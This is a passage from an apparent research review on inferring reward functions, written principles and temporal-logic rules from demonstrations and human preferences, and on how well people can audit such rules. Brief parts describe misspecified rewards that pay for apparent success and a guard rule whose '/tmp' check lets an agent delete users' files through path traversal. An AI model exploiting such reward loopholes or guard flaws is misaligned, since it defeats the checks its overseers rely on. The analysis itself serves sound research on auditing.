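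In *WATERFALL*, Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues (2026) try to do without descriptions or demonstrations. A vision-language model, which can interpret images and text, compares recordings of trained agents and picks the better one. The model's prior training, rather than evidence from people, determines what counts as progress, so this approach cannot discover an unwritten rule specific to one hospital.

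### How well the rewards work

Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE on 20 tasks in BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds where an agent follows instructions. They compared it with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a neural network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's and rewards the agent for fooling it. These are the success rates of agents trained with each reward:

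| Task | GRACE, 8 demonstrations per task | GAIL, 2,000 demonstrations per task | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| OpenTwoDoors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| OpenDoorLoc | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| OpenMatchingDoor | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| PlaceBetween | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| SortColors | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

GRACE did at least as well as GAIL on every task while using far fewer demonstrations. With only eight demonstrations, GAIL's success rate was close to zero on most tasks. But the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of code, because GAIL's network learned from pictures of the grid, while GRACE's functions could read the exact type and colour of every object.

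The results for OpenDoorLoc show that an inferred reward function can train agents better than the true one. The true function rewards only success, which an untrained agent seldom achieves, while an inferred one can also reward progress. The success rates therefore measure how easy a reward function is to learn from as well as whether it is correct.

A language model may already have seen BabyAI's code in its training data, so Sapora and colleagues designed three new tasks, the last three in the table. Agents almost always failed at two of them even with the true reward, so those results don't show whether GRACE inferred the right goal. In the third, OpenMatchingDoor, the agent has to find a key and open the door of the same colour. Agents succeeded 79% of the time with the true reward but only 35% with GRACE's, the largest gap on any task. One task isn't enough to show that GRACE depends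 on the model's familiarity with a task, but this is the only informative test on an unfamiliar one.

That result also shows that a reward function can separate expert states from others without training a reliable agent. Sapora and colleagues report that GRACE's functions reached an accuracy of 1.0 on all the BabyAI tasks, meaning that they scored every expert state above every negative one. Yet agents trained for OpenMatchingDoor failed about two-thirds of the time. The function may not have captured the goal of the task, or it may have rewarded success correctly but given the agent too little guidance.

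GRACE was also weaker on Humanoid, a simulated walking robot with many joints. Its rewards led to average scores of 5,809 and 5,921 with two language models, compared with 6,521 for GAIL with 200 demonstrations and 6,455 for the true reward. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language models struggled with the long lists of numbers that describe the robot's state.

Even for a simpler robot, the one-legged Hopper, the code is hard to interpret. It gives rewards and penalties for features known only by number, and includes this line:

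```python
reward += jnp.minimum(0.0, state[0]) * 2.0  # Bonus for negative feature 0
```

The comment is wrong. If feature 0 is −1, the line adds −2, which is a penalty. Agents trained with GRACE's Hopper rewards still scored about 97% as high as those trained with the true reward, so nobody would have noticed the mistake from the agents' scores.

Code is also poorly suited to tasks that require recognising things in images, such as Sapora and colleagues' example, "navigate to the cat". *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) instead has a vision-language model do the scoring and uses demonstrations only to improve the model's written instruction. A person can read the instruction, but not the criteria the network uses to apply it.

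### What the negative examples teach

For BabyAI, the negative examples came from an agent acting at random. For a test on Android phones, the positive examples were recordings of people using the Clock app, and the negative ones showed people using other apps, such as Calculator and Settings. GRACE reached perfect accuracy here too, but a function that only checked whether the Clock app was open would have done the same.

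The function GRACE wrote for setting a timer reads the requested time from the instruction. It gives some reward for opening the timer tab, more for each correct digit, and 100 points once all the digits match, even if nobody has started the timer. That may be enough for the test task, ClockTimerEntry, but not for someone who needs the timer to run. Recordings from Calculator can't reveal this difference, but a recording in which someone enters the right time and forgets to press start could, if it were labelled as a failure.

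This is a near miss, an example that is almost right but still unacceptable. Sapora and colleagues found the same problem in BabyAI. In OpenTwoDoors, GRACE often proposed functions that ignored the order in which the agent opened the doors. The positive examples for BabyAI were only the last states of the demonstrations, and two open doors look the same whichever was opened first. An agent acting at random would rarely open both in the wrong order. In SortColors, some functions rewarded the agent for picking up both balls and dropping them anywhere. Sapora and colleagues say that a relevant negative trajectory easily fixes such errors.

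GRACE's third stage could supply near misses automatically, much as ICRL finds violations. If the porter's first function rewarded any quick delivery, a robot trained with it would take the corridor on red, and that trip would become a negative example. However, Sapora and colleagues used this stage to improve rewards only for the simulated robots, not for BabyAI or Android.

The stage also has a weakness, which is that it treats everything the agent does as negative. If the robot tries the outdoor route on red, that trip becomes a negative example even though the route may be allowed. Once the robot has learned to use the lobby on red, those trips become negative examples too, although they are identical to the porter's. In GRACE, "negative" means "not done by an expert", which is much broader than "forbidden". A function that separated the expert's trips from the agent's as well as possible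 might therefore reject anything unusual, the same mistake as banning everything the demonstrators didn't do.

### Why a test for success may contain no prohibition

A test for success usually looks at the result, while a prohibition often concerns how someone achieved it. The porter's rule needs both:

```python
def reward(run):
    for step in run.steps:
        if step.place == "corridor" and step.light == "red":
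            if not run.emergency:
                return -100
    return 100 if run.delivered else 0
```

The last line checks for success, and the loop contains the prohibition. Without the loop, the function would still give 100 points to all the porter's runs, including the emergency, and 0 to any run in which the sample never reached the laboratory. If those are the only examples, both versions fit them perfectly, and a search biased towards short programs will choose the one without the prohibition.

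The function also needs access to the colour of the light. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) warns that reward code can do exactly what its author intended and still be wrong for the task if the available variables leave out something important.

Some methods deliberately prevent the learned code from adding prohibitions. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixels*, use five demonstrations to learn a program φ that measures progress. On each step, the robot receives any reward for success plus γφ(s′) − φ(s), where s is the old state, s′ is the new one and γ is the discount factor. If γ is 1, these additions cancel along the way:

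$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \big[\varphi(s_{t+1}) - \varphi(s_t)\big] = \varphi(s_N) - \varphi(s_0)$$

The total reward from φ depends only on where the run starts and ends. This closes Zhou and Li's loophole, because dropping the key cancels the reward for picking it up. But the porter's routes all start on the ward and end at the laboratory, so they all earn the same total, and taking the corridor on red stays as attractive as before. Xu and colleagues want this property because it stops a faulty φ from changing the goal, but it also stops a correct φ from adding a rule. Any prohibition therefore has to be in the original reward or in a separate constraint.

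To learn the prohibition and its limits, the program needs examples that rule out each of the simpler functions:

| Run | Label | Function it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Routine sample, corridor on red | Unacceptable | Any delivery is fine |
| Routine sample, corridor on green | Acceptable | Never use the corridor |
| Emergency, corridor on red | Acceptable | Never use the corridor on red |
| Routine sample, outdoors on red | Acceptable | Always use the lobby on red |

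The first row comes from the trainee's run, and the second and third come from the porter's own runs. The fourth would come from a colleague who went outdoors without anyone objecting.

Altering good examples is one way to generate near misses. Davidson and colleagues replaced random parts of their game programs, then trained a scoring function to prefer the originals. A search guided by these scores produced new games, and human raters judged those most similar to the originals to be about as human-like as the real ones. For the porter, a program could change the light to red in the record of a green-light run, which gives the first row of the table. But changing a red-light run so that the porter went outdoors instead of through the lobby would give the fourth row, which is acceptable. The alteration alone doesn't determine whether a new run breaks a rule, so someone who knows the hospital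 still has to label each one.

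## Written principles recovered from human preferences

A Python function can easily check whether the corridor light is red, but not whether a message is polite. A rule in plain English can refer to politeness, and a language model can judge whether a message is polite. Learned rules can then cover what people say and write as well as where they go.

The evidence usually consists of choices between two texts. Suppose nurses read several hundred pairs of messages that the hospital's delivery robot could send the ward when it runs late, and pick the better message in each pair. The goal is to find a short list of principles, such as "choose the message that gives an arrival time", that reproduces most of the nurses' choices. The same choices could train a neural reward model, but nobody could read its criteria. Researchers have mainly looked for such principles in choices between chatbot answers,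 because developers already collect these choices to train and rank language models.

### From choices to principles

In Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to judge answers. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start from the judgements and look for the constitution:

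$$\arg\max_{c}\; \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\, p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{subject to } |c| \le n$$

Here p_o stands for the people's choices, and p_M(c) for the choices a language model M makes when given c, a list of at most n principles. Agreement is the share of pairs on which the two sets of choices match.

No program can search every possible English sentence, so theirs generates candidates and tests them:

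1. A language model sees one pair and the winning answer, and proposes rules of ten words or fewer that might explain the choice. Each starts with "Select the response that".
2. The program groups principles with similar meanings.
3. It keeps one principle from each group, picked at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to every pair without seeing which answer won. It votes for one of the answers or marks the principle as not relevant.
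5. The program drops principles that don't help or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the best few, usually five.

A language model checks the finished list by using it to choose between the answers in each pair, picking at random if no principle applies.

When Findeis and colleagues skipped the testing in steps 4 and 5 and picked principles at random, agreement fell on all four datasets, in one case from 84% to 31%. The testing is needed because a language model can always propose a plausible reason for a choice, but many of these reasons don't hold for other pairs.

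### How well the lists reproduce the choices

The table shows average agreement over six runs:

| Choices to reproduce | Model without a list | Model with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary tastes, such as cats over dogs | 38% | 87% |
| Truthful, helpful and polite answers preferred | 100% | 92% |
| The same choices reversed | 0% | 84% |
| AlpacaEval: people's choices between chatbot answers | 73% | 68% |
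| AlpacaEval choices reversed | 27% | 66% |

Each of the first three rows comes from 30 artificial pairs, and Findeis and colleagues tested each list on the same pairs they used to build it. For AlpacaEval, they built each list from 65 pairs and tested it on 65 others.

The lists helped a lot when the choices differed from the model's own preferences, but on ordinary human choices GPT-4o did slightly better without a list. So when a judge given a list agrees with people 68% of the time, the list may account for none of that agreement.

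The reversed choices may not be stronger evidence, even though the model had to go against its own preferences to match them. Swapping all of GPT-4o's answers would have matched 72% of them, more than the lists achieved. Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few principles favouring bad answers can make the model reverse its judgement on all pairs, including those the principles don't cover. Their best list for the reversed choices fits this suspicion, since it matched 72% of the test choices even though two of its five principles describe good answers, such as one that "lists key takeaways clearly and concisely".

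The lists of principles need little data. A small neural reward model, further trained on the same 65 pairs, matched 69% of the original choices but only 38% of the reversed ones. With 324 pairs, it matched 50% of the reversed choices, compared with 61% for the lists. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model trained on far more data might do better.

### Better principles from better comparisons

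Because the program proposes principles from single pairs, some are far too specific. Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, found one that favoured the response that "engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq", a hot sauce. They asked the language model for more general principles and kept the most central principle in each group instead of a random one. In a second version, they also grouped the pairs first, by how the two answers differed in content, style and sentiment. They then gave the language model three similar pairs at once and asked for a principle that the pairs shared.

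| Dataset | Original method | First version | Second version | Unrelated list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rewritten to follow five known principles | 92.0% | 94.0% | 93.0% | 62.5% |
| UltraFeedback, pairs with clearly different ratings | 71.2% | 73.8% | 76.2% | 47.0% |
| Anthropic's harmlessness data | 60.7% | 60.6% | 60.8% | 56.6% |

The gain in the first row is one pair out of 50. The gain on UltraFeedback is larger and was measured on 500 test pairs, but Henneking and Beger kept only pairs whose ratings differed by at least two points out of five. On the harmlessness data, where the answers often differ only subtly, none of the lists did much better than a list of irrelevant tastes.

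They also tried two lists as instructions for writing answers. A small language model with a list in its prompt won about 47% of comparisons against the same model without one, and the difference from 50% is within the margin of error. Lists that help a judge choose between answers may therefore not help a model write better ones.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, first find how the two answers in each pair differ, then put the differences into words. They convert both answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and subtract one list from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that describes each difference using only a few features from a fixed set. They used 32 features, with about four of them active for any one pair. For each feature, a language model looks at five pairs in which the feature is strong and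 describes what they have in common, such as "uses emojis". Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, holding the difference in length constant.

Across seven datasets, predictions from describable features alone had an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a neural reward model. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking, so the describable features achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's advantage over guessing.

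Movva and colleagues also compared the top ten features from their method with the top ten principles from Inverse Constitutional AI on each of five datasets. After they controlled for length and the other items on the same list, 43 of their 50 features predicted people's choices, against 28 of the 50 principles. In one of the largest effects, which the principles missed, users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, voted against refusals. Refusing lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, often when the other answer was harmful.

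People who can read such a preference can decide not to teach it to a model. Movva and colleagues reversed the choice in the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the edited data. Accuracy on a set of safety tests rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where random guessing would give 25%, and the model's other scores hardly changed.

Both methods can find a preference only if some pairs contain answers that differ on it. If the two answers in a pair always take the same view of religion, the choices can't show whether people care about that view.

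### One list, several decisions

Different people can reach different verdicts from the same list of English principles, because they must decide what each principle means for a given pair and what to do when principles conflict. A clause in a logic program, by contrast, always returns the same result for the same facts.

Suppose the nurses' list has three principles: choose the message that gives an arrival time, choose the more polite message, and choose the message that explains the delay. One message reads "Arriving at 14:20". The other apologises and explains that the corridor light is red. The first principle favours the first message and the other two favour the second, so a majority vote picks the second. If the most reliable principle takes priority instead, and it is the one about arrival times, the first message wins. A language model given the same list could pick either message,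 and a reader couldn't tell why from the list.

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), two of whom had worked on the original method, measured how much this matters in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*. They separate three jobs: a discoverer proposes the principles, an annotator decides which answer each principle favours, and an executor turns those votes into a choice. They tested six language models on three datasets, with 30 principles per list. They also tried a refined method that drops weak principles early and rewrites middling ones using answer pairs that those principles predicted correctly and incorrectly.

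| Executor | Accuracy, original principles | Accuracy, refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that reads the list | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Most accurate applicable principle decides | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

With the original principles, the language model and the majority vote made the same choice on only 73.4% of pairs. Clifford and colleagues conclude that a score measures both the list and the method used to apply it. The language model can add its own criteria, and the lists often gave it little to apply. In 16 of the 18 original lists, at least half of the principles applied to fewer than 8% of the training pairs. One such list included a preference for "more specific hashtags". Language-model judges also have biases, and *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* compares ways of finding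 these biases without specifying them in advance.

Refinement raised the agreement to 78.4% and almost closed the gap in accuracy. Many of the refined principles include exceptions, such as preferring specifics "except when the prompt requests brevity", so the executor has less to decide. A designer who wants to check each decision can then use a majority vote and lose about one percentage point. A decision tree is a worse choice because a tree small enough to read has to ignore most of the principles. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) endpoints to reproduce a majority vote among d principles, which is 32,768 for 31 principles.

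The votes also depend on which model casts them. When two different models both judged that an original principle applied, they favoured the same answer 72.2% of the time. Refining the principles barely changed this rate, which rose to 73.0%. A single model that judged the same principles twice agreed with itself only 80.5% of the time, so much of the disagreement comes from models judging inconsistently. The three models that weren't small "mini" or "nano" versions agreed with one another 78% to 80% of the time, which suggests that stronger models may interpret principles more alike.

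Findeis and colleagues had seen a larger gap when they gave other models one list of principles for reversed choices. With the list, GPT-4o matched 70% of the choices, and two Claude models matched 59% and 60%. The Claude models matched only 24% and 37% without it, so the list still conveyed much of its meaning to them.

These principles also differ from the porter's rule in that they rank answers and forbid none. Under "Select the response that avoids illegal advice," one of two answers is still selected even if both explain how to commit a crime. Someone who wants a ban has to write it separately.

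### Whether a principle that predicts a choice explains it

People tend to choose longer answers. Findeis and colleagues tested the principle of selecting the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" on about 13,000 pairs. It applied to 97% of the pairs from Chatbot Arena and 97% of those from PRISM, a dataset of conversations with people from many countries. Where it applied, it matched the human choice in 57% of the Chatbot Arena pairs and 58% of the PRISM pairs. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) reports the same tendency in three collections of human choices.

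People tended to choose longer answers but reject redundant ones, which contradicts the wording's suggestion that they like padding. The principle of selecting the response that "contains redundant information" was right on only 40% of the Chatbot Arena pairs it applied to and 35% of those from PRISM.

Even so, the best list for the original AlpacaEval choices began with a preference for redundant information. On the full dataset, a nearly identical principle correctly predicted the choice in only about 21 of the 47 pairs it applied to. The wording probably came from the method. To vary the candidate principles, one of the two prompts in step 1 tells the language model that the annotators were looking for bad answers, so if the longer answer won, the model has to describe its length as a fault.

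A neutral principle such as "select the longer response" would not explain why readers preferred longer responses. They may enjoy long answers, treat length as a sign of thoroughness, or want information that the shorter answer left out. All three motives would produce the same choices. To tell them apart, researchers could pad the shorter answer without adding information and ask readers to choose again. Readers would choose the padded answer more often if they liked length or took it as a sign of thoroughness, but not if they wanted the missing information.

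Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what 1,396 PRISM participants said they valued with how they rated 29,347 answers. The survey asked about seven qualities, such as being factual and informative, but not about length. Yet length, formatting and the language of refusals were tied to the ratings at least as closely as text-based measures of the seven qualities were. Participants who said they valued a quality did favour models that other people saw as strong in it. These findings fit the idea that readers judge how informative an answer seems partly by its length. If so, a reader who says "I chose it because it was informative" could be truthfully reporting what they noticed, even though length would predict the choice better.

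Some people have preferences about length itself. Chen and colleagues found that participants who used their written comments to ask for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who asked for longer ones gave it more. A single principle for everyone would average the two groups' preferences.

Movva and colleagues hold length constant, but this removes only one misleading explanation. In one of their datasets, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. When they read the examples, they found that sustainability had nothing to do with the questions. Hostility to environmentalism seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left.

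How researchers select pairs can create a similar problem. Findeis and colleagues wanted to know why one group of PRISM participants liked the model Mistral-7b more than others did, so they took 30 pairs in which the group had chosen Mistral-7b's answer. The resulting lists favoured concise answers and matched 77% of the choices. But because Mistral-7b had won every pair, any principle that favoured its style would have scored well, whatever the group's reasons.

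Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that their principles only correlate with people's choices, that very different lists can fit equally well, and that someone could pick whichever list supports a prejudice about a group. Their software displays a warning about this. Clifford and colleagues later gave an example of different lists fitting about equally well. On PRISM, lists from two discoverers matched 65.7% and 66.0% of the test choices, but the first ten principles of one included understanding the user's concern and staying in character, while those of the other included advice on cash flow and regular maintenance.

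Their defence is that a harmful principle is worth finding even if nobody consciously followed it, because a reward model trained on the same choices may learn it too. Movva and colleagues make the same point about their features. This is a good reason to use the lists to inspect a dataset, but not to use them as rules in new situations, where the reason behind a choice matters. If the nurses chose longer messages because those gave an arrival time, a robot that follows "choose the longer message" could send them a three-sentence apology without an arrival time.

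One remedy is to ask the people who made the choices. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, 60.4% of annotators' explanations matched at least one feature active for that pair, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. So people's accounts of their reasons are informative but far from complete. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes a program that collects such accounts during the task. After each choice, the program lists in plain English a few preferences it might infer, and the person can keep, remove or change them. In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, these corrections improved predictions of choices the program hadn't seen. A nurse could use the same kind of screen to delete "prefers longer messages" and keep "wants an arrival time", even if the message with an arrival time had always been the longer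 one.

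## Whether people can check the learned rules

The main argument for formulas, clauses and lists is that people can check them. Auditability means a person can tell from the learned rules what they will forbid, and can correct them. This takes four abilities, and people can have some without the others.

A ward manager can easily read the rule "never enter the corridor while the light is red" and put it into other words. The manager may also be able to predict whether it allows a new case, such as a robot that enters on green and is still in the corridor when the light turns red, which it does. Spotting this error is harder, because the manager has to think of the case without being prompted. The manager then has to correct the rule without side effects. Changing "enter" to "be in" fixes the error, but a robot halfway down the corridor then breaks the rule as soon as the light turns red,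 whatever it does next.

### Looking for a plan that loses

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, looked for evidence that people can interpret temporal logic. They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed they can, but none had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors. They then ran an experiment with 62 adults, some of them volunteers from the general public and others from research groups in formal methods, the mathematical specification and checking of systems.

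Each participant saw a map of a capture-the-flag game and a rule in signal temporal logic (STL) that limited the blue team's movements. To win, blue had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red players, who stood still. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win, some such plan could lose, or no plan could obey the rule. After a tutorial and practice questions with feedback, they each judged 30 of 60 possible cases.

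The rules came in three formats: the raw formula, an indented English translation, and a decision tree. Participants preferred the English, but the format did not significantly affect their accuracy. On average they got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the 60 rules were valid, so answering "always wins" every time would have scored about 50%.

People usually recognized valid rules, but they also usually accepted rules that allowed blue to lose. Most of the errors were of this dangerous kind. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

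Familiarity with formal methods helped a little. But the 13 participants who rated themselves familiar were very confident, and just as confident when wrong as when right. A hospital therefore couldn't use an expert's confidence to decide which rules to recheck.

This was a hard test of spotting errors, because participants had to consider every plan that a rule allowed. The game was also new to them, while a porter would know much better what can go wrong in a corridor. But the rules were short, at 17 to 49 symbols, and winning had an exact definition, whereas real reviewers often have longer rules and vaguer aims.

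### Misreading "until"

Some errors start with misunderstanding what a formula means. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) surveyed students and researchers about linear temporal logic (LTL) and found that they repeatedly made the same mistakes.

Many people misread the sign-in rule, "not in the corridor until signing in". They think it allows a porter who stays out of the corridor to skip the desk, but "until" requires signing in at some point. About half of the 57 students in one round made this mistake, as did two of the 29 researchers, who each answered only some of the questions. The mistaken reading is the rule the hospital wants, so a reviewer who misread the formula would approve it, and the robot would make a pointless trip to the desk on every run through the lobby.

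A later survey, reported by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, included 24 people drawn from a research symposium on temporal logic and perhaps from the attendees' colleagues. The table gives the share of wrong answers. The questions differed between surveys, so only large differences between the columns mean much.

| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 24 symposium respondents |
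|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a formula in English | 23% | 15% | 20% |
| Write a formula from English | 47% | 28% | 34% |

The symposium respondents did better at deciding whether a particular run satisfied a formula, getting 8% wrong. So experts can tell fairly reliably whether a run satisfies a short formula, even though they describe one in five formulas incorrectly. Writing formulas is the hardest of the three tasks, which makes learned rules hard to correct, because repairing a formula means writing one.

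### Practice and worked examples

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to improve on the capture-the-flag results by making people work through examples. Their 55 participants each judged ten rules in a simpler game, in which blue had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming too close to red. One group only read the rules. The others had to draw three winning runs before calling a rule valid, or one losing run before calling it invalid. For some of these participants, software checked that each run obeyed the rule.

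| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Read the rule | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew runs, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew runs, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

These figures exclude eight people who gave up. There were only two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. The differences in accuracy between the groups were not significant. Drawing runs took about twice as long for little or no gain.

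The drawings also show how well people could apply a rule to a single case. Without feedback, 34% of the runs they drew broke the rule they were supposed to obey. Some of these came from people who weren't trying, but even when people got feedback, the software rejected 108 of 506 runs. These rules had 43 to 97 symbols, so people may not do as well with long formulas as the symposium respondents did with short ones.

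Drawing valid runs didn't necessarily help people find flaws. In the group without feedback, people who wrongly approved a flawed rule were more likely to have drawn runs that obeyed it. This can happen because a flawed rule can allow many winning runs as well as a few losing ones. One participant had a better strategy, which was to imagine that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, or having software generate runs that only just satisfy the rule.

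Training can also target the misreadings. In *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025) describe a free online tutor they built, in which each wrong answer choice matches a known misconception. If a learner keeps choosing answers that match the same misconception, the tutor explains it and sets more questions about it. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions, 23% of them wrongly. The most common mistake was to add an extra "always". For example, a learner might read "whenever the alarm sounds, be outside the corridor" as "once the alarm has sounded, stay out for good".

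This should help people read formulas, but it may not help them spot errors, since participants in the capture-the-flag study did no better with the rules in English.

### Ten practitioners' ratings

The most favourable evidence for readable rules comes from Ma and colleagues, who developed AutoSpec to repair rules for language-model agents. They asked ten people with over a year's experience of developing or deploying machine-learning systems to compare AutoSpec's rules with a language-model classifier. In each of four scenarios, participants saw what an agent had done, whether it was really safe, and each method's explanation of its decision. They rated both methods from 1 to 5:

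| | AutoSpec's rules | Language-model classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of understanding the decision | 4.97 | 3.45 |
| Ease of modifying the method | 4.83 | 2.73 |
| Trust in using it in production | 4.80 | 2.77 |

The rules got the higher rating in 101 of 120 comparisons, and the other 19 were ties. The difference in ratings was widest for ease of modification. Participants could suggest exact edits to a rule, but one worried that changing the classifier's instructions might "accidentally unblock those calls".

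These ratings measure how easy the tasks seemed. Participants already knew whether each action was safe, so they didn't have to predict anything or find a mistake. They suggested edits, but their scores don't depend on whether those edits worked. Siu and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, since their participants preferred the English format but were no more accurate with it, and their experts were confident even when wrong.

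The two studies also covered different questions. An explanation of why a rule blocked one action can be clear even when it is hard to see the full range of actions the rule allows. Ma and colleagues' results are good evidence that practitioners would rather work with rules, but weak evidence that they would notice a bad one.

### Predicates that nobody can read

A reader can understand a rule only as well as its predicates, which in AutoSpec are program functions. A reviewer who reads "block destructive commands except on temporary files" has to trust the function that determines which files are temporary. If that function only checks whether a file's path starts with "/tmp", it would accept "/tmp/../home", even though the two dots lead out of the temporary folder and into users' own files. The rule would then let an agent delete those files, even though it looks right.

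A programmer can spot this mistake by reading the function's code. Barnaby, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that users without programming expertise find it very hard to inspect an automatically written program. They work on programs that combine readable logic with neural networks, for example to search a collection of images, and even a programmer can't read every part of these.

The porter's rule would have this problem if a neural network identified the light's colour from camera images. If the network mistook red for green 5% of the time, the robot could follow its rule exactly and still enter the corridor on one in twenty red-light runs. The chance of an error also grows with the number of predicates. If a rule depends on five such networks, each right 95% of the time independently of the others, all five are right only 77% of the time.

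Such errors also make it harder to check a program by asking its user about examples. A user may correctly answer that a picture belongs in the results, but if a network has mislabelled the picture, the correct program will seem wrong and may be eliminated. Barnaby and colleagues designed a way of asking questions that allows for the networks' mistakes. The meaning of a principle written in English is even harder to establish, because different language models can apply the same words differently.

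### Rule sets too long to survey

The length of a rule list affects some kinds of checking more than others. Suppose a robot has 124 separate bans, the number of rules Xiong and colleagues extracted from driving data. If a ban stops the robot, software can identify it, and a person can judge that ban without reading the others. But to confirm that an action is allowed, a person has to check all 124, and if the rules can interact, there are also 7,626 pairs to consider. So even if each blocked action is easy to explain, people can miss a dangerous action that no rule bans.

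Many learning programs favour short rules, but the two STL experiments show that a short formula can still be very hard to check. Neither a formula's length nor the depth of its nesting significantly predicted accuracy in either experiment, though Siu and colleagues saw a slight trend towards more errors on complex rules. All their rules were fairly short, so the result doesn't show that 124 rules are as easy to check as five.

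### What a machine can check

Computers are good at considering every case, the part of checking that people find hardest. *Teaching LTL and ω-Automata with Spot* (Duret-Lutz, 2026) presents a web application for classroom use from Spot, a software library for LTL. The application can determine whether two formulas are equivalent or whether one implies the other.

Cho and colleagues' program learned the formula "((eventually blue) until green) until red" for visiting red, green and blue in that order. The formula is not equivalent to the intended rule. By the definition of "until", a run that starts on red satisfies the formula immediately, even if it never visits green or blue. Few people would notice this by reading the formula, but a reviewer could detect the mismatch by writing the intended rule separately and having a computer compare the two.

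The same approach can reveal the side effects of a correction. In Ma and colleagues' example, a ban on shutil.rmtree partly undid the exception for temporary files. The rules use three predicates, which give eight possible combinations. The ban changes the verdict from "allow" to "block" for three of them, and the file is temporary in two of those three. A reviewer who saw a list of the three changes would probably notice the problem.

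However, a computer can only compare a rule with something written down. If the reviewer forgot about emergencies when writing the intended rule, the comparison won't find the missing exception. The comparison also assumes that the predicates are correct, so it wouldn't detect the faulty test for temporary files.

When nobody can write the intended rule, software can instead turn a formula back into examples. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a tool called STL Debugger, which generates a signal that satisfies the user's formula. Often the user can see at once that the signal isn't what they meant, and revises the formula. Even researchers with a background in logic found the tool helpful. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) also uses feedback when translating plain language into STL. In tests with seven language models, precise feedback made the result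 depend much less on the translating model's ability.

### Judging runs instead of formulas

*Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, by Prasad, Austen and colleagues, presents PICK, a tool that lets people choose a formula without reading any. A language model turns the user's description into candidate formulas, typically about four. PICK then computes examples on which the candidates disagree, and the user accepts or rejects each example.

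Suppose two candidates for the sign-in rule differ only in whether the porter must eventually sign in. PICK could show the ward manager a run in which the porter goes through the lobby without visiting the desk. If the manager accepts the run, PICK counts one vote against the candidate that requires signing in. If the manager also accepts a similar run outdoors, PICK counts a second vote and eliminates that candidate. The manager thus avoids the usual misreading of "until" without needing to understand the operator.

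PICK requires two votes to eliminate a candidate formula because people make mistakes. In early trials, one vote was enough, and many participants eliminated every candidate. If that still happens, the user at least learns that none of the formulas fits or that their own answers conflict.

In controlled studies, PICK made users significantly more accurate with text-search patterns and access-control policies. With LTL, novices did as well as people trained in it. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) reports that these novices had to classify a median of 8 runs with three candidates, 10 with seven and 13 with nine.

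This is the best evidence here that ordinary users can help find the right formula, and they can do so by judging single cases, without having to read logic. But the method works only if the right formula is among the candidates. If every candidate lacks the emergency exception, they won't disagree about it, so PICK won't ask users about it, although users can add examples of their own.

Several learned formulas often fit the same demonstrations, and asking a person about other runs could separate them. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a program that starts from a few labelled runs and asks about others on which the remaining formulas disagree. Each answer eliminates every formula that conflicts with it. If each answer halved the candidates, narrowing a million formulas to one would take about 20 questions. But the paper's example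 uses a simulated teacher, and a person who gave one wrong answer could eliminate the true rule.

### Inspecting a neural reward model

Anyone with access to a neural reward model can run it on a new case and get its score, even though nobody can read the model as a rule. For a single case, this is more reliable than asking a person to interpret a formula, but it is hard to know which cases to try.

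People can test a network by changing one detail of a situation and keeping everything else the same. If the network gives the corridor a 98% chance of being allowed when the light is green and 2% when it is red, the light clearly matters in that situation. But the light may not matter at night or on another ward. Twenty yes-or-no inputs produce over a million situations to check, and a model that scores text has far more possible inputs.

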